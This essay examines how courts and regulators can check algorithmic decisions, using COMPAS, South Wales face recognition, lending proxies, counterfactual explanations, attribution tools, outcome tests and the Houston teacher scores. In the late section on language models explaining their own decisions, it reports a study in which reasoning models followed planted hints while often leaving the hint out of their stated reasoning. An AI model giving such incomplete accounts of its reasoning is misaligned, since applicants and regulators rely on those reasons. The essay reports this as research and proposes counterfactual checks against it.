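In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin gave considerable weight to a defendant's chance to check his own file. Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the risk tool that ProPublica's journalists studied. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge cited the risk assessment, among other reasons, in ruling out probation.

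Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighed the factors. Loomis argued that this kept him from checking the score's accuracy, even though due process gave him a right to a sentence based on accurate information. The court rejected this argument. The COMPAS report listed 21 questions with their answers, including 12 earlier arrests and five or more returns to custody while on parole. Loomis had the same copy of the report as the judge, so he could check the answers against what he knew of his record and contest any that were wrong.

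That safeguard would have been enough for the loan applicant with the namesake, but it only covers the file. If Loomis had been arrested 11 times rather than the 12 in his file, he could have pointed out the error, but he could not have found out whether the extra arrest affected his score. The court added that he could have argued that other information showed the score was inaccurate, but that is hard to do without knowing how the score was calculated.

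An inspector can know that a system uses a variable without knowing how it uses it. In Loomis's case, both parties agreed that COMPAS took gender into account, but they disagreed about how. Loomis argued that it treated gender as a factor in crime, while the state argued that it asked everyone the same questions and then compared men with men and women with women. Because the method was secret, the parties could not settle the question, and the court did not settle it either. It held that using gender made the scores more accurate in either case and that Loomis had not shown that the trial judge relied on gender.

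The comparison data were even more obscure. A defence expert, David Thompson, testified that the trial judge did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin described the comparison group as a national sample and acknowledged that nobody had yet completed a study of how well the tool worked on Wisconsin's population.

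The court required any sentencing report with a COMPAS score to include written warnings about the tool's secrecy, the lack of a Wisconsin study, and the questions researchers have raised about whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. It also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The warnings alert judges to what nobody has checked, but do not require anyone to check it. The court upheld the sentence, partly because the trial judge said it would have been the same without COMPAS.

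### What the model learned from

A lender that trains a model on its past loans knows who repaid only among the people it lent to. Suppose it used to refuse nearly everyone with less than two years at their address. The training data then contain very few such people, and those few are probably unusual, since a loan officer made an exception for them. The score for someone with 14 months at her address is therefore based on little evidence, and neither her file nor the list of variables would show this.

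The target matters at least as much. The lender might train its model to predict defaults, payments more than 30 days late, or which applicants its loan officers used to reject. A model that predicts the officers' rejections will reproduce their prejudices along with their good judgement.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, make the best case for inspecting this material. They distinguish two algorithms that people tend to confuse. The "screener" gives each applicant a score, and the "trainer" produces the screener from past data. Outsiders worry about the screener because they cannot read it. Kleinberg and colleagues would rather inspect what people gave the trainer, because those inputs involve human choices.

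They compare a firm that trains a model with a human recruiter accused of discrimination. The recruiter may lie about her reasons or be wrong about them, so a court has to guess at her motives. The firm, however, has to choose a specific outcome to predict, assemble a set of records and decide which variables to give the training algorithm. If the firm keeps the data and a record of these choices, a court can examine them.

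In one of their examples, a police department uses a model to select recruits. If the department trains the model to predict how many arrests each applicant would make, it will favour people likely to make many arrests over those who would get on well with the neighbourhood. A court can ask whether arrests were a reasonable outcome to choose. With a human recruiter, the court would first have to find out what she was looking for.

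An inspector can also notice what a firm failed to collect. An employer might buy rankings of four-year colleges, which white students attend at relatively high rates, but not of two-year colleges. Or it might record where applicants went to school but not how well they did there, which hurts good students from bad schools. Kleinberg and colleagues add a check that doesn't require reading the screener, in which an auditor trains another model with the same data and target. If the auditor's model is much more accurate, the firm may have deliberately left its own model inaccurate, at some group's expense.

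They call the trainer the opposite of a black box, arguing that the data and the target more or less determine the result. I think this is too strong. As they acknowledge, when several variables carry the same information, the trainer may pick any of them. Two neural networks trained on identical data can also disagree about applicants close to the cutoff. The question of motive remains too. In another of their examples, a data-entry firm measures its staff by hours at work rather than by data entered, which may disadvantage women with more to do at home. The records would show that the firm chose hours, but they might not show whether it did so because of the effect on women.

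Still, a court with those records knows what the firm chose, which is more than it usually learns about a recruiter. Kleinberg and colleagues say this holds only if the law requires firms to store the training data and the other components and to make them available. Without such safeguards, they think discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

### Faces in South Wales

South Wales Police ran a trial of live face recognition software without having its training data or any right to see it. Cameras scanned crowds, and the software compared the faces with a watchlist. Edward Bridges challenged two deployments, in December 2017 and March 2018, and won on several grounds in the Court of Appeal in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). One ground was that the force had not met the public sector equality duty, which requires British public authorities to have due regard to the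 need to eliminate discrimination.

Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, explained that face recognition can produce more false matches for groups that are poorly represented in the training data. Checking whether this had happened would require at least a breakdown of the data by sex and race. The manufacturer, NEC, would not release the details because it considered them commercially sensitive. One of its managers testified that the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide spectrum of ethnicities. Jain replied that this was not enough information to tell.

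The police offered their own figures, from an officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. The alerts were wrong 66% of the time for men and 82% for women, though two people with unusually generic faces accounted for some of the false alerts on women. The officer saw no sign of bias. The Court of Appeal found that his figures could not show whether the system was biased, because the force deleted the data of people who set off no alert, so nobody knew how many women or black people had walked past the cameras.

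The court held that the police force had broken its duty because it had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. It did not find that the software was biased, and Bridges had not alleged that it was. NEC's wish for confidentiality was understandable, but it did not relieve the police of a duty they could not delegate. Officers checked each match before acting on it, but this did not meet the duty either, because people also make mistakes recognising faces.

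In both Wisconsin and South Wales, a public body used a system that a company kept partly secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this because Loomis could check his answers, but the Court of Appeal did not, because the duty to enquire fell on the police. The two courts applied different law, but the English approach is better suited to a defect like bias, because Bridges would have learned nothing about bias from studying the input about himself, a picture of his own face.

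The judgment does not require inspecting the training data, since "independent verification" could also mean testing the software. Testing would probably be necessary in any case, because a training set with equal numbers of men and women does not guarantee equal error rates.

### Why deleting a variable deletes so little

If an inspector finds race or religion among a lender's inputs, removing it usually leaves the same information in the other variables. Gillis calls the belief that removal is enough "the input fallacy".

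Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. Postcode A has 80 applicants from the first group and 20 from the second, and postcode B has 20 from the first and 80 from the second. Someone who knows only the postcodes, and guesses "first group" for A and "second group" for B, will correctly classify 160 of the 200 applicants. Without the postcodes, they would get about 100 right by guessing.

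Suppose the lender's model takes 10 points off everyone in postcode B and has never received data on anyone's group. The first group loses 2 points on average and the second loses 8. The postcode is a proxy, meaning a permitted input that carries information about a forbidden one.

The lender could delete the postcode too. But suppose three weaker variables remain, each of which identifies the right group for only 140 of the 200 people. If their errors are independent, the majority of the three identifies the right group for about 157 people, nearly as many as the postcode does. No single variable on the list looks particularly suspicious. A model with 50 variables can combine them in many more ways.

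Gillis and Spiess demonstrated this with a simulated lender, using records of mortgage applications made in Boston in 1990. The records do not include whether people repaid, so they simulated defaults using the lenders' approvals and realistic overall default rates. They trained a model on 2,000 borrowers, with about 50 variables each, and applied it to another 2,000. They did this once with race among the variables, once without race, and once without race or the ten variables most correlated with it.

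Removing race left the predicted risks for white, black and Hispanic borrowers about as far apart as before. Removing the ten correlated variables as well narrowed the gap but did not close it. In her later article, Gillis adds that the gap narrowed partly because a model with fewer variables distinguishes less between borrowers of any kind.

Using the same Boston records, Gillis also removed each borrower's age group (above or below the local median) and tried to predict it from the remaining variables, then did the same for marital status. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.84 for age and 0.9 for marital status. A score of 0.84 means that, given one older and one younger borrower, the prediction would put them in the right order 84% of the time. The variables were mostly traditional mortgage ones, and Gillis expects that lenders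 with data on shopping or web use could predict these traits more accurately.

Because the defaults were simulated, the size of the gaps cannot be applied to any real lender. The persistent gap also does not prove that the model inferred people's race. Gillis and Spiess assumed that race had no direct effect on default, so the groups' predicted risks could differ merely because their incomes and debts differed. The scores for age and marital status measure how well a model could recover those traits, not what a lender's model does with that information. But the exercise shows that the absence of race from a list of inputs is very weak evidence of equal treatment in any sense beyond that absence. Even Kleinberg and colleagues, who are much more optimistic about inspection, concede that a model without race or sex as inputs may be using a correlated proxy.

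Banning proxies for race requires defining them. If a proxy is any variable that correlates strongly with race, the ban misses variables that predict race only in combination, and it may rule out much of what lenders normally use. If a proxy is a variable that helps predict default only because it correlates with race, almost nothing qualifies. Even a postcode contains other information about default, such as how local house prices are moving. In 2019 the US housing department proposed letting lenders defend a model by showing that none of its factors was a close substitute for a protected characteristic, but it dropped this defence from the final rule a year later.

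Deleting the forbidden variable can even widen the gap between groups. Gillis imagines two groups of equal ability, one of which faces discrimination when applying to college. A lender cannot observe ability, so it uses college attendance instead. Without group membership as an input, the lender's model marks down everyone who did not attend, including able people whom colleges unfairly turned away. If group membership is included, the model can give less weight to missing college for the group that faced discrimination, and in Gillis's simulation this narrowed the gap. It is doubtful that American law would let a lender use race this way.

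The data can still help someone who suspects discrimination. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) argues that a plaintiff with access to the data can identify proxies and measure how much they explain, and that a more opaque algorithm only makes this more expensive. But the plaintiff has to analyze the data statistically, not just read a list of inputs, and has to know which group each applicant belongs to. A lender that has avoided collecting data on race cannot supply that information, and Koene and colleagues note that storing it just for testing conflicts with the European principle of keeping personal data to a minimum.

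### When the input is a letter or a photograph

So far the inputs have been columns in a table. Suppose the lender also asks applicants to explain in writing why they want the money, and has a language model read the answers. The list of variables gains one entry, "applicant's statement", from which an inspector can learn almost nothing about the information the model receives. The statement may mention a pension, a pregnancy or a mosque. Even if it doesn't, the spelling and phrasing may suggest the writer's age or first language. The lender can't remove these details by deleting individual variables because they aren't listed separately.

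Photographs are harder for a lender to strip of sex, age and skin colour, because removing them from a picture of a face would leave little of the face.

The applicant can still check that the statement is hers and that nobody has altered it. Any other check requires the training data, and there the lender is probably in the same position as South Wales Police. Developers of large language models mostly do not publish the text they train them on, so a lender that rents such a model has no training data to show a regulator. It could at least keep the instructions it gave the model, which are the closest thing to a stated target.

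### What the inputs can settle

Inspecting the inputs answers some legal questions, and a few can be answered no other way. One is whether a recorded fact about a person is true, since experimenting with the lender's model would not reveal that the late payment was somebody else's. Another is whether an authority made proper enquiries before it used a system, as the South Wales case shows.

Inspection can also show whether a model used a forbidden characteristic directly. Regulation B, which Gillis and Spiess quote, generally bars American creditors from considering characteristics such as race in any system for judging creditworthiness. A lender with a model can prove that race was not an input if its records are complete, whereas a loan officer who meets an applicant cannot prove that race played no part in the decision.

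But checking the inputs is also the easiest test for a lender to pass. Regulation B no longer supports claims about unintended effects, so more now depends on whether the lender took race into account. Home loans also come under the Fair Housing Act, and the US Supreme Court accepted claims about effects under that statute in 2015. Where a claim depends on whether the lender considered race, deleting the race column may be a good defence even if the results hardly change. Gillis would have regulators test the results instead of the inputs.

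The applicant with the namesake has a simpler problem. She can get the lender to correct her file, but she won't learn from the correction whether she was denied the loan because of the error. To test the lender's claim that she would have scored 61, someone has to change the 2 to a 1 and run the model again.

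## What does changing the inputs reveal?

A regulator with access to the lender's model could correct the number of late payments and get a new score in seconds. If the new score is 61, the lender denied the applicant a loan because of the stranger's late payment.

A counterfactual query means running the system again with one or more inputs changed to see whether the output changes. To run one, a regulator needs the original file, the version of the model that made the decision, and black-box access, meaning permission to submit inputs and see outputs without seeing the code, weights or training data.

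### Three queries about one refusal

Suppose the lender's model also takes the applicant's postcode, and the regulator changes one input at a time:

| Change to the file | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | Refused |
| One late payment instead of two | 61 | Approved |
| Debts of 7,000 euros instead of 9,000 | 61 | Approved |
| A postcode across town | 54 | Refused |

From the debts result, the applicant learns that she would have got the loan if she had owed 2,000 euros less and nothing else had been different. The CJEU thought a national court might accept this kind of information as a sufficient explanation. But she can't conclude from it that her debts were the main reason, since correcting the late payment has the same effect. Paying off 2,000 euros now also may not get her the loan, because other entries in her file may change if she sells her car to do it, and the lender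 may have a new model or a higher cutoff by then.

The postcode result is easier to misread, because it shows only that this move, on its own, would not have helped this applicant. A third postcode might have changed her score, and the same move might matter to someone with a different income. The other inputs may also carry much of the same information as the postcode. A model that ignored postcodes would give her the same result, so the result alone doesn't show whether this model uses them.

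*Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) describes an imbalance for auditors who test a system from outside. If a rule forbids a system to treat people differently by race, one pair of files that differ only in race but get different decisions establishes a breach. An auditor who finds no such pair can only be statistically confident that such pairs are rare, because nobody can test every possible file. A few hundred queries cover a tiny fraction of the possible inputs to a system that reads photographs.

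### Finding the nearest approved file

The regulator chose her three changes by guessing. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way to search for the smallest change that produces the wanted result. Their method looks for the altered file *x′* that minimises

λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the applicant's real file, *x′* is the altered file, *f*(*x′*) is the model's score for the altered file, and *y′* is the score she wants, 60. The first part of the formula is the squared gap between the score and the target, multiplied by a weight λ. The second part, *d*(*x*, *x′*), is the distance between the two files. A larger λ gives more weight to reaching the target score relative to keeping the changes to the file small.

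Measuring distance takes some care, because a difference of 1 is trivial in euros of debt and considerable in late payments. Wachter and her co-authors divide the change in each input by how much that input typically varies, then add up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = the sum, over all inputs *k*, of |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. To find it for debts, the lender takes the median debt among its applicants, works out how far each applicant's debt is from that median, and takes the median of those distances. Suppose the MAD is 4,000 euros for debts and 1 for late payments. Measured in MADs, owing 2,000 euros less is a change of 0.5, and removing one late payment is a change of 1.

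| Altered file | Score | Squared gap from 60 | Distance | Total if λ = 0.01 | Total if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 54 | 36 | 0 | 0.36 | 36 |
| One late payment | 61 | 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 2 |
| Debts of 7,000 | 61 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.5 |

With λ at 0.01, the best file is the unchanged one, which isn't useful. The method therefore raises λ step by step until the best file comes close enough to the target. Of these three files, that is the one with smaller debts. A full search would also try amounts in between and might find that 7,300 euros is enough.

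The ranking depends on how the lender measures the size of a change. If late payments varied more among the lender's applicants, removing one would count as a smaller change and might come first. If more than half the applicants had no late payments, the MAD would be zero and the formula would fail, so the lender would need another measure. These choices affect what the lender tells the applicant, even though they are not part of the model.

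Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam score and their race. For each of five students, they searched for changes to the inputs that would produce an average predicted grade. With a plain squared distance, the search changed one student's earlier grade average to 8.4 and another's to −1.6, both of which are impossible. With the MAD version, it changed the exam score and kept the earlier grades the same.

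The counterfactuals for the two black students also changed their race. According to one, the student would have had an average prediction if he or she had been white and had scored 33.5 on the exam. The three white students' explanations mentioned only the exam. The same network produced all five, so a white student could have concluded from his explanation that race played no part. Wachter and colleagues warn against this inference. Although a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that race affected the decision, the absence of such a change is not evidence that race had no effect.

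The title of their paper promises explanations "without opening the black box", which is true for the person who receives one. Their search method, however, uses the same optimisation software that trains the network, and it is efficient because the software can calculate how each small change in an input moves the score. A regulator with only black-box access can still search by trial and error, but needs many more queries.

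### Does the explanation match the model?

In CK's case, the Vienna court wanted to know how anyone could tell whether an explanation was true. Doshi-Velez and colleagues had already described a test. They treat the explanation as a separate system, a simple rule that makes its own prediction from the same file the model uses. A checker then compares the two predictions, first on the applicant's real file and then on slightly different versions of it.

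Suppose the lender explains the refusal with the rule "we refuse applicants like you who have two or more late payments, and approve the others". The rule and the model both refuse the applicant's real file, and both approve it when the checker reduces her late payments to one. But if the checker also lowers her income by 100 euros, the model might return 59 and refuse, while the rule still approves. The checker can repeat this for a hundred nearby files and report, for example, that the rule and the model agreed on 93, listing the seven exceptions.

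The checker should vary inputs that the explanation doesn't mention. The false rule "we refuse applicants like you who owe more than 7,500 euros" would pass every test that changes only the debts, but it would fail when the checker removes a late payment, because the model would then approve an applicant whom the rule refuses.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a certain proportion of agreement, or require agreement only in certain kinds of case. Someone would still have to decide which files count as nearby. They would not expect an explanation about a frail, elderly patient to hold for a young one, though they might expect it to hold for someone just as old but less frail. A lender that could set the boundary itself would be tempted to set it narrowly. A data protection authority could run this test on a company's explanation without publishing anything about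 the model. That would have given CK a way to have the explanation checked, which the CJEU's judgment did not.

### Randomising an input

A query about one altered file gives a yes-or-no answer. Datta, Sen and Zick's *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* measures how much an input matters by replacing its value with values drawn at random from other people's files.

In one example, a removals firm uses a model to choose staff. The model receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights, and the men in the data can generally lift more than the women. The model hires 20% of the women. Both gender and lifting ability correlate with being hired, so correlation cannot show which of them the model uses. The analyst therefore replaces each woman's gender with a random entry and leaves her other entries unchanged. The number of women hired stays the same. When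 the analyst randomises lifting ability instead, the number of women hired rises by 20%, which shows that the model was using lifting ability.

In general, the influence of input *i* is *Q*(*X*) − *Q*(*X* with *i* randomised), where *X* is the real files and *Q* is whatever the analyst wants to measure, such as the share of women hired or the gap between women and men. For a single person, it is the probability that randomising the input would change the decision. If the refused applicant were given 100 other people's late payments in turn, and the model approved her 70 times, the influence of late payments would be 0.7.

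The experiment establishes what the model used. This can matter a great deal in an American discrimination case, because an employer may be able to defend a lifting test as a business necessity. Whether the job requires that much lifting is a separate question, and the women who fail the test are still excluded.

Some inputs matter only together. Suppose randomising the applicant's debts changes her refusal 10% of the time, randomising her late payments changes it 30% of the time, and randomising both changes it 80% of the time. Datta and colleagues share out the 80% with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each input adds over every order in which one could randomise them:

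- Debts add 0.1 if they go first and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 if they go second, which averages 0.3.
- Late payments add 0.3 if they go first and 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 if they go second, which averages 0.5.

The two shares add up to 0.8. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017) notes that this formula is the only one with a certain set of desirable properties, and that it takes a lot of computing. Two inputs have four subsets, but 50 inputs have more than a quadrillion, so analysts have to estimate the shares from a sample.

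Randomising also has a drawback. Drawing debts without regard to income can produce a person who earns 500 euros a month and owes 200,000. The model may never have met such a person in training, so its score for her is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants. An analyst could instead draw debts only from people with similar incomes, but that would bring back the correlation between debt and income, and the analyst would be measuring something else. A 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, makes the general point that a figure for an input's influence has no meaning until the analyst has specified how the input was changed. A lender's report of "late payments: 0.5" is therefore of very little use unless it includes that information.

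### Too many true answers

At least two counterfactuals for the applicant's file lead to approval, and probably hundreds more do so by combining small changes to several inputs. All of them are true. Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that which of them she should hear depends on what she wants to do with the answer.

If an applicant is refused a loan and wants to get one next year, she needs to know what she can change, so being told "you would have been approved if you were three years younger" doesn't help her. But if she wants to challenge the refusal, that sentence could be the most useful thing the lender can tell her, because the lender may have no right to hold her age against her. The inputs that people can't change are often the ones the law protects. A search for practical advice excludes those inputs, so it will tend to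 miss the best grounds for complaint.

The lender also has an interest in which answer it gives. It may truthfully mention her debts and leave out her age. Huang and Grote would let her rely on any counterfactual that depends on a forbidden input, even if it isn't the smallest change or the main reason, but someone has to find that counterfactual first. They imagine a job applicant who is neither white nor male and is rejected by a model. The model would still have rejected the applicant as a white woman or as a black man, but would have selected a white man for interview. Checking race and sex one at a time would miss this. Three forbidden characteristics produce seven combinations to try, and ten produce 1,023.

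Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people run their own queries on the model, a limited number of times and with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The limit is necessary because each output reveals something about the model, and enough outputs could allow someone to rebuild it or infer facts about other people. The proposal is sensible but expensive, and they don't say how much expense is tolerable.

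People may misunderstand even a well-chosen counterfactual. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a bank that tells a loan applicant to increase her account balance to $14,000. She will naturally assume that people in similar circumstances would get similar advice. This can be false for a complex model, and the explanation includes no warning about it.

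Huang and Grote make a philosophical argument and do not test whether counterfactuals help people win challenges. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) criticizes researchers in this field for seldom testing their methods rigorously on real users. It describes a pilot with 20 online workers and a two-day study in which 41 people faced realistic credit applications, but both examined which explanations people prefer, and an applicant may well prefer one that gives her no grounds to complain.

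### Three thousand refused applicants

There is better evidence on whether the tools describe credit models accurately. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports tests by FinRegLab, an American non-profit, and Stanford researchers of both tools sold to lenders and free ones. The team trained several credit models on real American credit records from 2009 to 2017, then selected 3,000 people whose chance of default was above 10% according to one of the models. They used each tool to identify four factors behind each person's refusal, since American refusal notices usually give no more than four.

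Most of the tools used either SHAP or LIME. SHAP estimates Shapley values like the ones above, while LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour for inputs close to one person's file.

Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the researchers devised two indirect tests. In one, they looked for another person who closely matched the refused applicant on the four factors. If those factors really explained the refusal, the model should refuse the lookalike too. In the other, they improved the four factors and ran the model again. The averages for the complex models, which used hundreds of inputs, were:

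| How the tool chose the four factors | Lookalikes the model approved | Refusals that turned into approvals |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, taking the factors that pushed hardest towards refusal | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

On the first test, LIME was barely better than choosing at random. It did much better on a simple logistic regression. Some tools used SHAP but ranked factors by size alone, ignoring whether they counted for or against the applicant. These tools also did worse on complex models. A lender could buy a respectable tool, make a small mistake setting it up, and send thousands of people inaccurate reasons without noticing.

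The tools often disagreed. Given the same applicant and the same complex model, two tools from the best group shared on average 1.8 of their four factors, and two tools picked from the whole field shared 0.7. Some of this disagreement is less serious than it sounds. One tool might list payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late, but both would probably appear on a notice as "late payments". When the researchers grouped factors by the kind of information they contained, the best tools agreed on 2.25 out of four.

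Advice about the future was much worse. The researchers asked the companies for changes that would get each person approved within a year. On average, the suggested changes worked for 80% of people with the logistic regression and 27% with the complex neural network. The most successful tool reached 73% on that network by proposing an average of 538 changes per person. Across all the tools, many suggested changes were also larger than any the researchers had seen real borrowers make in a year. When two companies advised the same person about the neural network, their suggestions had nothing in common 82% of the time.

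Blattner and her co-authors do not see this as an argument against complex models. With hundreds of inputs, each has a small effect, so changing four rarely achieves much. The sample also included people far above the 10% limit, whom no realistic change would help, and the models were less refined than those lenders use. But an applicant whose notice lists four reasons will probably assume that fixing those four things would get her the loan, and for most people in this study it would not have.

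### When the model gives its own reasons

A lender that uses a language model to read applicants' statements can ask the model why it recommended a refusal. The answer will be fluent and will look like what the law requires. But somebody should check it against the model's behaviour, and can do so with a counterfactual query.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

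The percentages may be quite different for the stronger models that have since replaced these two, or for loan applications instead of exam questions. But the experiment shows that an explanation can sound complete and still leave out the input that decided the outcome. If an applicant's statement mentions a mosque, a regulator should delete that sentence and run the model again, regardless of the model's explanation. Editing text is harder than changing a 2 to a 1, because a new sentence may alter the tone or length as well as the fact in question. Changing only the sex of a face in a photograph is harder still.

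### From one applicant to two hundred

Everything so far has concerned single decisions. Kroll objects that a right to individual explanations does not address how a system treats whole groups. Wachter and colleagues largely agree, and expect large-scale statistics to be better for finding systematic bias.

The simplest statistic is an outcome test, which compares a system's results or error rates across groups. Suppose the lender approves 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 35 of 100 from another. The ratio of the approval rates is 35 / 50 = 0.70. American employment regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.80, such as this one, as a sign of possible discrimination.

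The rule is crude, and it comes from hiring rather than lending. If the lender had approved 10 of 20 people in one group and 7 of 20 in the other, the ratio would also be 0.70, but a gap of three people could easily be luck. With 100 people in each group, a gap of at least 15 points would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Ratios are also unstable when approval is rare. A lender that approves 2% of one group and 1% of another has a ratio of 0.50 but a gap of only one percentage point, which is why Datta and colleagues measure the difference instead.

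A low ratio doesn't show why the groups differ. As Blattner and colleagues summarise the American law on unintended discrimination, showing a disparity is only the first of three steps. The lender may then answer that its practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The complainant can still win by showing that another practice would meet the same need with less harm to the group.

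Finding that alternative means building other models and running the outcome test on each. Lenders have traditionally looked for the inputs that contribute most to the gap and dropped them. In the FinRegLab study, this made the models noticeably less accurate and hardly any fairer. Software that searched from the start for models that were both accurate and fair did much better. So a regulator can show that the lender could have used a better model without understanding why the existing one produces a gap.

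Approval rates can even suggest the wrong direction of bias, because they ignore what happens after the loan. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studied about 80,000 personal loans from an American online platform whose model used neither race nor gender. Loans to men and to black borrowers earned less than loans to others, which suggests the platform had been relatively lenient with them. The model underestimated the risk for black borrowers and overestimated it for women. Comparing approval rates alone could not have revealed these errors, nor would inspecting the model's inputs.

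### Two kinds of error in Florida

The best-known outcome test of an algorithm is ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016). Its journalists obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was charged with new crimes over the next two years. Treating medium and high scores together as a prediction of reoffending, they found:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
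|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the third row was the right test. A judge sees a score without knowing whether the defendant will reoffend, and a given score meant roughly the same risk whatever the defendant's race.

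Both sides' figures were correct. Later in 2016 and in 2017, Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, no risk score can satisfy both standards except in special cases. An invented example with two groups of 100 people shows why. In one group, 50 people will reoffend, and in the other, 20 will. The tool meets Northpointe's standard because 60% of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend. It also catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group.

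- In the first group it catches 30 of the 50 reoffenders. To make these 60% of those flagged, it must flag 50 people, so it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 who would not reoffend, or 40%.
- In the second group it catches 12 of the 20. It must flag 20 people, so it wrongly flags 8 of the 80 who would not reoffend, or 10%.

Better programming could not remove that difference while keeping the rest equal, unless the tool became perfect. Someone has to choose which kind of equality matters, and statistics alone can't determine the answer. The choice affects which model looks fair. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in a shorter paper with the same title as their report, found that different measures of disparity ranked their credit models in different orders. A law that requires an outcome test without naming the measure leaves the choice to whoever runs the test.

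Another weakness of the COMPAS figures, which no choice of measure can fix, is that they count people who were charged again rather than people who committed crimes. If the police watch one group more closely, more of its offenders will appear in the data.

### New York's published ratios

New York City goes further than most places in requiring outcome tests. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary that includes each group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often, the same calculation that produced the lender's 0.70. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age or disability. Employers must also tell candidates in advance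 that they will use the tool.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 has complied. But that ratio is also useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue the employer under other discrimination laws, which gives employers a reason not to publish.

Few employers seem to have published the documents the law requires. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for them and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody can tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be ignoring the law.

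The city department in charge has done little to find out. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the department relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and received hardly any. This is unsurprising, since rejected candidates who were never told about a tool wouldn't know to complain about it. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

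## What must be recorded so that a decision can be run again?

Replaying a decision means running it again with the recorded inputs and software version to see whether the output is the same. To test the lender's claims, a regulator needs the model used to refuse the applicant and the file containing the model's inputs. The lender may have neither by the time the applicant complains. In Houston, Texas, a school district moved to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody outside one software company could replay.

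### The Houston teachers

The company, SAS, compared how much a teacher's students improved on standardised tests with the state average for that grade or course. It divided teachers into five bands according to the result and its statistical uncertainty, and a figure below −2 put a teacher in the lowest band. In 2012 the district made low scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

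The teachers' union sued, and the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how little anyone could check. SAS kept its code secret from both the district and the teachers. The district never verified the scores or paid anyone else to do so, and it conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert witness could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had.

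The district had also told teachers that it would not recalculate one score alone, because changing one teacher's information would mean paying SAS to rerun the analysis for everybody, and all the other teachers' scores might change. The judge was troubled that the district put cost before accuracy, but he was more worried by the "house-of-cards fragility" of a system in which one wrong score could alter the rest. A teacher would have needed the data behind everyone else's scores to verify her own.

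In a footnote, the court defined what the teachers were entitled to check. A score is accurate if the vendor correctly applied its own algorithm to the right data, using software that worked properly and had been tested and maintained. The right data include the test scores of all the students in the comparison. The court dealt separately, later in the opinion, with whether the score measures good teaching.

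On accuracy, the court relied on an older case about two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed for drug use based on a laboratory test. When they wanted their own test, the urine samples no longer existed. An appeal court overturned the dismissals. The controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and had cross-examined its director, but they could not test the samples themselves. Houston's teachers also had general descriptions of the method but no way to repeat the calculation.

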